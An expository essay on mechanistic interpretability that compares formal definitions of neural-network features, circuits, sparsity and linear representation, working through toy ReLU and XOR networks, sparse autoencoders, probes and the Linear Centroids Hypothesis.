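# Formal definitions of features, circuits and sparsity in neural networks, and how to test them

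## Activations, features and circuits: the basic vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the function's errors on example data. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not choose how the trained network computes its output from its input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internal calculations.

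Researchers describe those calculations with a few terms. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a plural subject in a sentence. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation that performs a recognisable task. Researchers also say that networks represent features linearly, that features and circuits are sparse, and that complex representations are composed of simpler ones. These descriptions were informal at first. Exact definitions came later, some of them competing, and they differ greatly in how strong a claim they imply. Under a loose enough definition of a feature, every network contains features, even an untrained one. It is therefore worth asking which restriction in each definition prevents this, and answering requires some background on what happens inside a network.

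### Layers and activations

Most networks are stacks of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes a layer as the map $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$, where $x$ is a vector of input numbers, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants (the biases), and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the result. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single map of the form $Wx+b$.

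Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$a_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad a_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=a_1+a_2.$$

For the input $(3,1)$, the sums before the ReLU are $(2,-2)$, the neurons take the values $(2,0)$, and the output is 2. For $(1,4)$, the sums are $(-3,3)$, the neurons take the values $(0,3)$, and the output is 3. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, $|x_1-x_2|$, which no network without a nonlinearity can do.

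The pair $(a_1,a_2)$ is the activation vector, or activation, and the plane it lies in is the activation space. A direction is a vector in that space, with positive multiples of the vector counted as the same direction. Reading an activation along a direction means taking their dot product. Reading the two activations above along $(1,-1)$ gives $2$ and $-3$, the signed differences of the inputs.

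Language models mostly use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

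leaving out some rescaling steps. The attention module moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately and has the form $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $W_1$ usually maps $h$ up to a much larger number of neurons. Each component adds its output to the running vector $h$, which researchers call the residual stream. At any layer the stream therefore equals the initial embedding of the token plus everything that the components so far have written. This makes it natural to ask how much a single attention module or MLP block contributed, although the terms of the sum are not independent: later components compute their contributions from what earlier ones wrote.

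The individual coordinates of an activation are not always meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this for word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and they give the residual stream as another example. A layer with a ReLU does have a privileged basis, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change its effect. They use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis.

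### The picture of 2020 to 2022

Much of today's vocabulary comes from a study of a single image classifier, InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental unit of a network and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. Their glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, and a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them.

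Their best-documented example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When they slowly rotated such a photograph, the neuron stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves. When they set all the weights by hand to use the same method, the result behaved much like the original. They concede that the neurons might still have some rare second use. The example illustrates what they meant by calling circuits falsifiable, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

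Other neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things and are usually called *polysemantic*. One in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared visual property that would explain the mixture. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each corresponds to 25 possible connections between meanings.

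A circuit for cars suggested how polysemantic neurons arise. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over many neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and proposed that it saves neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

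Elhage and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in a toy model, where the "features" are the coordinates $x_i$ of an artificial input vector. Each coordinate is zero with probability $S_i$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the vector to $h=Wx$, which has fewer dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$. With five features, two dimensions and no zeros in the data, the trained network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network represents four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

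Superposition causes interference between features. Levine calculates it for five features arranged as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If only one feature is active, its two neighbours falsely read 0.31 and the other two features read below zero. Adding a bias of $-0.31$ and then applying a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and lowers the true one to 0.69. The linear version of the network has no comparable way to remove interference, and it never went into superposition in the experiments.

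It is less certain whether large language models do the same. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But Barez and colleagues point out that the existence of such polysemantic neurons does not prove that a layer has more features than neurons. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

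### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Three tools supply most of the evidence about features.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat y=g(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A linear probe succeeds if some weighted sum of the activation at the last word exceeds a threshold when the subject is plural and stays below it otherwise. Success shows that a linear function can extract the information from the activation, but not that the network uses it. In the two-neuron network above, a probe can use $a_1-a_2$ to identify the larger input without error, but the output $|x_1-x_2|$ does not depend on which input is larger.

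An intervention changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output. It can set a component to zero (ablation), add a vector to the activation (steering), or copy in a value that the network computed for another input (activation patching). It can also remove a direction $w$ by replacing $h$ with $h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}w$, a step used in amnesic probing. Removing $(1,-1)$ from the activation $(2,0)$ leaves $(1,1)$. The output is still 2, so the later computation did not use the information about which input was larger. This test is conclusive in a two-neuron network, but it may not be in a large one because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a second copy of the information elsewhere can keep the behaviour intact. Interventions can also push a network into states that it never reaches on its own. If we run the example on $(1,4)$ but patch in $a_1=2$ from the run on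 $(3,1)$, the activation becomes $(2,3)$ and the output becomes 5, although no input makes both neurons positive at once.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without being told which ones to look for. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network under study. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z,$$

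and training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ form a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as $h$ has dimensions, and $z$ lists how much of each goes into the reconstructed activation. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it. The columns normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every column, without becoming any sparser. The penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be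 large, so some newer designs drop it and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients. Levine raises an open question about all of these designs, whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system in which the activations are easier to describe.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The sparsity of an SAE is *activation sparsity*, which means that few features are active on any one input. It is a property of a set of features together with a distribution of inputs, and the activation vector itself may have no zeros. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes sparsity as each feature being active on a small fraction of inputs. The two versions are not equivalent. If each of 100,000 features is active on one input in a thousand, an average input has 100 active features, and some inputs will have far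 more if the features tend to be active together.

People also call a circuit sparse when it has few components. This sense of sparsity applies to the part of the network that produces one behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient for the behaviour all at once. They estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

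In a third usage, called compositional sparsity, each step of a computation takes only a few variables as input. This is a property of both the function and the way it is broken into parts. It does not restrict how many steps there are or how many are active.

Sparse connections, sparse activations and small circuits are separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, adding a thousand positive numbers two at a time takes 999 steps. Each step has only two inputs, but every step is necessary and active on every input. A single neuron that adds the same numbers at once is a circuit with one component, but that component depends on all thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may need only 50 features for each input, while a behaviour that spans many inputs uses thousands.

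### What a definition has to supply

In 2020 Olah and colleagues quoted the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Six years later, Simon and colleagues report in a survey of deep learning theory that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They find that many researchers instead assume informally that activations encode the values of internal variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can understand at some level. Their ten open problems include how to define the learned features formally.

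A usable definition of a feature must first specify what kind of object a feature is. The 2020 glossary defines a feature as a function of the input but then treats features as directions. These are different kinds of object, because two networks could share a function of the input, while a direction belongs to one layer of one network.

A definition also needs a rule for when two objects count as the same. The usual convention for directions ignores positive scale, so $v$ and $2v$ are the same direction, but $v$ and $-v$ are different. Dictionaries are harder to compare. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initializations can learn different dictionaries, and without such a rule we can't tell whether these give conflicting or equivalent descriptions of the network.

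Finally, some possible observation must be able to contradict the claim. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers to be the features. Every coordinate of an activation is a function of the input, so someone who chooses the features afterwards can pick the coordinates and find that each is represented perfectly linearly. Circuits have the same problem because the whole network is a subgraph of itself and reproduces its own behaviour exactly. The claim "there is a circuit for this behaviour" is therefore always true unless there are limits on what the circuit may contain. A claim is easier to refute if it specifies the feature in advance. Suppose the claim is that the hidden layer of the two-neuron network represents the value of $x_1$. The inputs $(3,1)$ and $(4,2)$ both produce the activation $(2,0)$, so no function of that activation,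 linear or otherwise, can return $x_1$, and the claim is false.

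## Ways to define a feature

The competing definitions are easiest to compare on a network small enough to understand completely. Take one with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1, that computes exclusive or (XOR): the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x+y),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x+y-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2.$$

| Input $(x,y)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
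|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1, and $h_2$ computes their logical AND. Since $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ produce the same hidden activation, the hidden layer retains how many inputs are 1 but not which. We know everything about this network, so if two definitions assign it different features, the disagreement must come from the definitions.

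### Properties, concepts and directions

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. The broadest allows any function of the input. The XOR network has four possible inputs, so there are $2^4=16$ functions that assign each input a 0 or 1. All 16 would be features of the network, including $x$, which cannot be recovered from the hidden layer. Because this definition doesn't mention the network, no fact about the network could show that a function isn't a feature. Elhage and colleagues objected for a different reason: they wanted "cat" and "car" to be features and "cat + car" to be a mixture of two features, but the definition doesn't distinguish them.

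An obvious fix is to require that the activation determine the property. This excludes every function that gives different values for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Eight functions remain: the two constants, AND, XOR, OR (at least one input is 1), and the negations of these three. Also requiring the readout to be linear excludes none of these. The three hidden activations $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ don't lie on one line, so a weighted sum plus a constant can take any three values on them. For example, OR is $h_1-h_2$, AND is $h_2$, and XOR is $h_1-2h_2$. Linearity is a substantial restriction only when there are many more distinct activations than dimensions.

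Another working definition counts a property as a feature only if people can understand it. The directions $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-2)$ qualify, because reading along them gives the count, OR, AND and XOR. Reading along $(3,-1)$ gives 0, 3 and 5, which distinguishes the same inputs as the count but matches no familiar concept, so it is not a feature. Which directions qualify depends on the observer. Elhage and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might use a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Human judgement can also be too generous. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even on random structure.

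Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, whose activation both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour that goes with it. In the XOR network, reading along $(2,1)$ gives 0, 2 and 5, so a threshold of 3.5 detects AND perfectly. But removing this direction from the activation never changes the output, because it is perpendicular to the output weights $(1,-2)$, so it cannot be a feature for AND. Removing $(0,1)$, which sets $h_2$ to zero, changes the output for the input $(1,1)$ from 0 to 2, so $(0,1)$ can be a feature for AND.

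However, more than one direction can meet the causal condition. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ also detect AND with a suitable threshold, and removing either changes the output. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that finding one direction that steers a language model towards refusing does not show that this is the only way the model represents refusal.

Joshi and colleagues instead make the definition as weak as possible. They call any subspace of a representation a feature, and treat whether that subspace means anything as a separate empirical question. Every line through the origin of the XOR network's hidden plane is then a feature. This avoids arguments about which directions count as features, but it also means that "the network has a feature" is no longer a finding. The only empirical claims left are about what a particular subspace predicts or affects.

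### What a larger network would give a neuron

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) uses a less direct working definition, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Its example is the curve detector, which appears repeatedly in vision models. When a small model mixes several properties in one polysemantic neuron, Elhage and colleagues hope that a large enough model would give each property its own neuron.

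We can't apply this definition to the XOR network by inspecting its weights. The two-neuron network from the previous section, $\text{ReLU}(x-y)+\text{ReLU}(y-x)$, is the same size and also computes XOR on inputs of 0 and 1. But its neurons detect "$x$ without $y$" and "$y$ without $x$", and we can't recover either property from our network's hidden layer. To find out which properties reliably have their own neuron, we would have to train many wide networks from different random starts and see which neurons recur. AND would be a feature only if the AND neuron recurred.

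That makes the definition testable, but only for a given training method, dataset and task. Without the word "reliably", every property would again be a feature, because someone could build a network by hand with a neuron for any function they liked. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, objects that the definition assumes features are useful without explaining why.

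### The primitives of an algorithm

Many researchers mean something stronger by a feature: a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes features as functions that recognise specific properties of the input and form the fundamental computational units of a network. The usual analogy is decompilation, which recovers readable source code from a compiled program. But the analogy assumes that there is one algorithm to recover, and even the XOR network has several:

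- Count the ones and subtract 2 if both inputs are on. The variables are the count and AND.
- Compute OR and AND and subtract the second from the first. The variables are $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$, and their difference is the same output, $h_1-2h_2$.
- Sort the inputs into three cases (no ones, one, two) and answer 0, 1 or 0.
- Memorise the four inputs and their answers.

Each description is correct on all four inputs, and interventions on the hidden layer do not distinguish counting from OR-minus-AND. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$ and we set $h_2$ to zero. The counting description predicts an output of 2, the count. In the OR-minus-AND description, the same intervention lowers AND from 1 to 0 and raises $h_1-h_2$ from 1 to 2, so the prediction is also 2. The two sets of variables differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, so any intervention on one translates exactly into an intervention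 on the other.

The sum $x+y$ is never negative on these inputs, so the network would behave identically without the first ReLU. This weakens the argument for preferring the count and AND because the ReLUs act on $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately.

We can distinguish some of the descriptions by trying new inputs. For $(0.5,1)$ the network outputs 0.5, but the memorised table has no row for this input and the three-case description has no case for a total of 1.5. Which algorithm the network "really" implements therefore depends partly on which inputs the description has to cover.

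Nor does a sparse autoencoder necessarily return the variables that a programmer would choose. With the neurons' own axes as a dictionary, the activation $(2,1)$ needs two coefficients, 2 and 1. With the directions $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ instead, the second scaled to length 1, it needs a single coefficient of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, and they cost the same on the other three inputs. The second has fewer non-zero coefficients and a smaller sum, so the SAE objective prefers it. Its entries mean "exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on", which is the description by cases. (A later section asks when sparsity singles out one dictionary.)

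Finding the primitives has been hard even in networks that people study because they are simple. One such network adds numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Researchers first checked every possible input and confirmed that its MLP block multiplies sines and cosines, which describes the block's result but not the steps that produce it. One of them later conjectured that the neurons approximate two squares and take the difference, using the identity $ab=\frac{(a+b)^2}{4}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$. Further work found that the neurons approximate a trigonometric integral.

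Joshi and colleagues describe this situation in terms of causal inference. Evidence identifies an equivalence class, the set of explanations that the available interactions with the model cannot distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, a new kind of intervention can distinguish explanations that were equivalent under earlier experiments.

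Cases and memorised entries can still be useful features. If a network behaves alike on all inputs within a case, a tester can check each case instead of every input. Some knowledge, such as celebrities' birthdays, probably has no more compact description than a list. "The primitives of the algorithm" therefore defines a feature only if we also specify which inputs and interventions matter and how compact the description must be.

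### Extracted and used

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines features as the characteristics of the input that a network, or a part of one, extracts and uses to form its output. If the network extracts a characteristic but doesn't use it, the paper calls it a *spurious* feature. This differs from the usual meaning in machine learning, where a spurious feature is one that a model relies on but shouldn't.

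One definition uses the geometry of ReLU neurons to distinguish the properties a network extracts from those it uses. Each neuron is inactive on one side of a hyperplane and active on the other. Under this definition, a network extracts a property if some hyperplane could separate the activations of inputs that have the property from the activations of inputs that don't. It uses the property only if an actual neuron's hyperplane separates them.

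In the XOR network, the boundary of $h_1$ separates $(0,0)$ from the other inputs, and the boundary of $h_2$ separates $(1,1)$ from the rest. By this criterion the network uses OR and AND but does not use XOR, even though XOR is its output, because the last step is linear and has no boundary. The ReLU in $h_1$ does not change its value on any of the four inputs, so we can replace $h_1$ by $x+y$ and get the same outputs, but then no neuron has a boundary for OR. The geometric criterion is therefore narrower than the verbal definition and can depend on details of the network that do not affect its behaviour.

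Walker and colleagues support the criterion with a lemma that if two sets of inputs have consistently different activation patterns (which neurons are on and which are off), then a hyperplane can separate the two sets' activations in some intermediate layer. They prove this by inferring from the different patterns that some neuron fires for only one of the sets, and taking that neuron's boundary as the hyperplane.

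Even when two sets of inputs never share an activation pattern, there may be no single neuron that separates them. XOR is an example. Let one set be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the other be $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose neuron $h_1$ is on when at least one coordinate is 1, and neuron $h_2$ is on only when both are. Both inputs in the first set give the pattern on–off, while $(0,0)$ gives off–off and $(1,1)$ gives on–on, so the sets never share a pattern. But $h_1$ doesn't separate the sets because it is also on for $(1,1)$, and $h_2$ doesn't because it is also off for $(0,0)$.

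The lemma's conclusion happens to hold here, because $h_1-2h_2$ separates the hidden activations, but it fails for a slightly different network. Suppose the inputs $x$ and $y$ are each $-1$ or $1$, and the hidden neurons are $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(y)$. Suppose also that one set contains $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the other contains $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. All four patterns are different. The hidden activations are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ for the first set, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the second. Both pairs have the midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$, so no line can separate them, and the lemma is false as stated.

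A weaker version of the lemma holds. If a single neuron is on for every input in one set and off for every input in the other, its boundary separates the activations that feed into it. If we only know that the patterns always differ, then for any two inputs from different sets, some neuron is on for one and off for the other, but it may be a different neuron for each pair. Walker and colleagues' broader warning, that separable activations don't prove that the network uses the feature, doesn't depend on the lemma, because the direction $(2,1)$ in the XOR network already shows it.

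### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

Walker and colleagues propose to look for features in a different place altogether. Within a region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network is an affine map, $f(x)=Ax+b$. The XOR network has three such regions, if we let $x$ and $y$ be any real numbers:

| Region | Output | Centroid (whole network) | Centroid (hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
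| $x+y<0$ | $0$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $0<x+y<1$ | $x+y$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $x+y>1$ | $2-x-y$ | $(-1,-1)$ | $(2,2)$ |

The centroid of a region summarises its affine map in one vector. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The centroid is

$$\mu=J^\top\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, so $\mu$ is the sum of the rows of $J$. For a single output it is just the gradient. For the hidden layer in the region $x+y>1$, both rows of $J$ are $(1,1)$, which gives $(2,2)$. The formula works for any differentiable network, and software can compute it without building the whole matrix.

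The name comes from a 2019 result by Balestriero and colleagues on how a layer divides its input space. Each region has a centroid $\mu_q$ and a number $\tau_q$, and consists of the inputs for which $\|x-\mu_q\|^2-\tau_q$ is smaller than for any other region. Because of $\tau_q$, a centroid can lie outside its own region. The hidden-layer centroid $(1,1)$ does, since its coordinates sum to 2. The boundary between two neighbouring regions is perpendicular to the line joining their centroids, so the boundaries are parallel if the centroids of successive regions lie on one line, as with $x+y=0$ and $x+y=1$ here.

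The Linear Centroids Hypothesis is that features correspond to directions among the centroids, not among the activations. Inputs share a feature if their centroids point in the same direction, meaning the network responds similarly to small changes in them. Walker and colleagues derive this from a prior hypothesis that collections of regions with parallel boundaries represent the features. The derivation depends on that prior hypothesis being true, so the support has to come from experiments.

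On the XOR network, the answer depends on whether we differentiate the whole network or only the hidden layer. Three of the four inputs lie on a boundary, where the derivative is undefined, so we use the usual software convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at 0. For the whole network, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have centroid $(1,1)$, the input $(1,1)$ has centroid $(-1,-1)$, and $(0,0)$ has the zero vector. These match the three cases in the description by cases. For the hidden layer alone, the nonzero centroids are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, which point the same way. Comparing directions therefore reveals OR but not AND, even though $h_2$ is an AND detector.

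The vector of ones is also an arbitrary choice. It adds up the output coordinates, which makes sense if those coordinates are meaningful. But an MLP block writes into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so merely changing the basis would change the block's centroids.

The main experiment on spurious features uses FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Walker and colleagues gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely the colour correlated with the class, over six levels from random to fully determined. At each level they trained five networks, each with three convolutional layers followed by a two-layer classifier. For every network they then trained two linear probes to predict the colour, one from the activations that enter the classifier and the other from the classifier's centroids.

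The activation probes could predict the colour even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, whereas the accuracy of the centroid probes depended on how relevant the colour was. Walker and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers. They conclude that centroids filter out spurious features.

The result for random colours supports them, but the rise with correlation is weaker evidence. A probe that detected only the class would predict the colour perfectly when the two correlate fully, and less accurately as the correlation fell. The centroid probes could therefore show the same rise even if the networks ignored colour and relied on shape. Recolouring the test pictures and counting how many predictions change would test directly whether a network uses colour.

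In a second comparison, Walker and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations and on the centroids of two image models, DINOv2 and DINOv3. For each direction in a DINOv2 dictionary, they looked for the most similar direction in the corresponding DINOv3 dictionary. The centroid dictionaries matched closely. In the activation dictionaries, many directions had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and they regard these directions as artefacts. But cosine similarity between directions from two models is only meaningful if the models' coordinates correspond, and separate training doesn't guarantee that. A low value could equally mean that both models represent the feature, but along different directions.

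In 2023, Clement and Joseph patched the neurons in one layer of the language model GPT-2 Large one at a time and found one that makes the model predict the word "an". Walker and colleagues tested their method against this result. They scored each neuron in the layer by how much changing it moved the centroids, relative to the centroids' length, averaged over 256 points near the activation for a suitable prompt. The "an" neuron ranked at the 99.8th percentile. The score is a useful shortcut for narrowing down a search, although this test covers only one neuron on one prompt.

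The centroids also pass a basic check that the broadest definitions of a feature fail, because the centroids' structure is not already present in every untrained network. In a small network that learns whether a point lies inside a star, the centroids of points along the edges initially have much the same arrangement as the points themselves. They line up into separate directions only during training.

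### Features from the structure of the data

Brill starts from the data instead of the network. A good representation should group inputs that call for the same behaviour, whatever the architecture. Brill models the space of possible inputs as a $d$-dimensional grid. A task like writing text includes many smaller tasks, such as coding and poetry, so each grid point $x$ has its own local function $f_x$, and the correct output is $f_x(x)$. Two neighbouring points are linked if their local functions agree on both points. Chains of linked points form clusters. A network can generalise within a cluster, but it has to memorise isolated points.

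Brill further assumes that the format of the input has no systematic relation to this structure, and so fills each grid point at random with probability $p$. The mathematics of such random clusters is percolation theory. In high dimensions the clusters contain hardly any loops, so we can treat the grid as a tree in which each point has $z=2d$ neighbours. The expected number of points in the same cluster at $l$ steps from a filled point is then

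$$g(l)=z(z-1)^{l-1}p^l.$$

Each further step multiplies this number by $(z-1)p$. Below the threshold $p_c=1/(z-1)$, the number shrinks with distance and every cluster is finite, while above it one infinite cluster appears. With 100 dimensions, the threshold is $1/199$, or about 0.5%.

The model implies three types of features. *Context features* identify the cluster, or part of a cluster, to which an input belongs, such as French text or Go code. *Component features* are coordinates within a cluster, which the network needs to compute the right output there. *Surface features* reflect the form of the input or purely logical relations such as modular arithmetic, and Brill expects them to be a small minority. There should be many context and component features below the threshold, few of either just above it, and many component features but no context features far above it. Each input belongs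 to only one cluster, so context features that identify whole clusters are sparse, and Brill expects SAEs to work mainly on data below the threshold.

The model's most specific prediction is that component features should generally need four-dimensional representations, because near the threshold, for $d\ge6$, the number of points in a finite cluster grows as the fourth power of its radius. A dictionary of separate directions would break these features up. Engels and colleagues found features with more than one dimension in language models, for the days of the week and the months, but these form circles. This agrees with Brill that features can need several dimensions, but not that the number is four. A representation with the wrong shape might also be a surface feature, so the prediction can be falsified only if such exceptions really are rare.

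Applying the model to XOR brings back the problem of several algorithms. If the local function at every point is XOR itself, all four inputs belong to one cluster, with $x$ and $y$ as its coordinates. But each local function could instead be a constant, equal to the correct answer at that point. Neighbouring inputs differ in one coordinate and so have different answers, so no inputs are linked and the network has to memorise all four answers. Both choices describe the same task, so features derived from the data are unique only if something other than the correct outputs fixes the local functions.

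Theorists who study *feature learning* define an input's features as the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, $\phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x)$, and call the dot product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ the kernel. In the limit of very large initial weights, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the network only learns to combine the features it started with. Feature learning means that the kernel changes. Under this definition, every untrained network has features, and the empirical question is whether training changes them.

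*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) analyses the opposite extreme, two-layer networks with very small initial weights. The error falls in steps, and at each step a dormant neuron becomes active and the network acquires a feature. In networks that learn modular addition, the features are waves of particular frequencies, and the network learns those with the largest coefficients first. Unlike the other definitions, this one predicts when a feature will appear. But what counts as a feature still depends on the network. Features are singular modes in fully connected linear networks and principal components in attention-only linear transformers.

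## What "linearly represented" can mean

Several of these definitions treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The claim that networks represent features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. These papers don't all make the same claim. "Direction" can refer to several different mathematical objects, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

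### Four versions of the hypothesis

In the oldest version, a feature is represented linearly if changing only that feature always shifts the representation by about the same vector, so that $h_b-h_a\approx v$ whenever inputs $a$ and $b$ differ only in the feature. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found word embeddings in which the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Steering with $v$ relies on the same idea. How well the claim holds depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that the GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

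In another version, a feature is linearly represented if a readout, such as a linear probe, can compute its value as a weighted sum $w^\top h$, perhaps plus a constant.

The toy models of superposition involve the claim that the whole activation is a weighted sum $h=b+\sum_i x_iW_i$ of feature directions $W_i$ with strengths $x_i$. This is more demanding than requiring a good readout for one feature, which a network could have even if the rest of its activation had no such structure.

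Finally, a feature may occupy a subspace of several dimensions. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

To compare the four, suppose we describe every activation in new coordinates, $h'=Ah+t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed vector. A displacement becomes

$$h'_b-h'_a=(Ah_b+t)-(Ah_a+t)=A(h_b-h_a),$$

so $v'=Av$. A readout has to return the same number as before, which means that $w'^\top(Ah+t)+c'=w^\top h+c$ for every $h$. This requires $A^\top w'=w$, or $w'=A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ applied to $w$.

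| Version | Claim | After $h'=Ah+t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | $h_b-h_a\approx v$ | $v'=Av$ |
| Readout | $w^\top h+c$ gives the feature's value | $w'=A^{-\top}w$, $c'=c-w'^\top t$ |
| Weighted sum | $h=b+\sum_i x_iW_i$ | $W_i'=AW_i$, $b'=Ab+t$, same $x_i$ |
| Subspace | the feature occupies a subspace $U$ | $U'=AU$, same dimension |

If $A=\text{diag}(1,10)$ and $t=0$, the change of coordinates stretches the second coordinate by a factor of ten. The perpendicular displacements $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$, which point in almost opposite directions (their cosine is $-99/101\approx-0.98$). Readouts keep their values. For example, reading $h=(2,3)$ with $w=(1,1)$ gives 5, and in the new coordinates, reading $h'=(2,30)$ with $w'=(1,0.1)$ also gives $2+3=5$.

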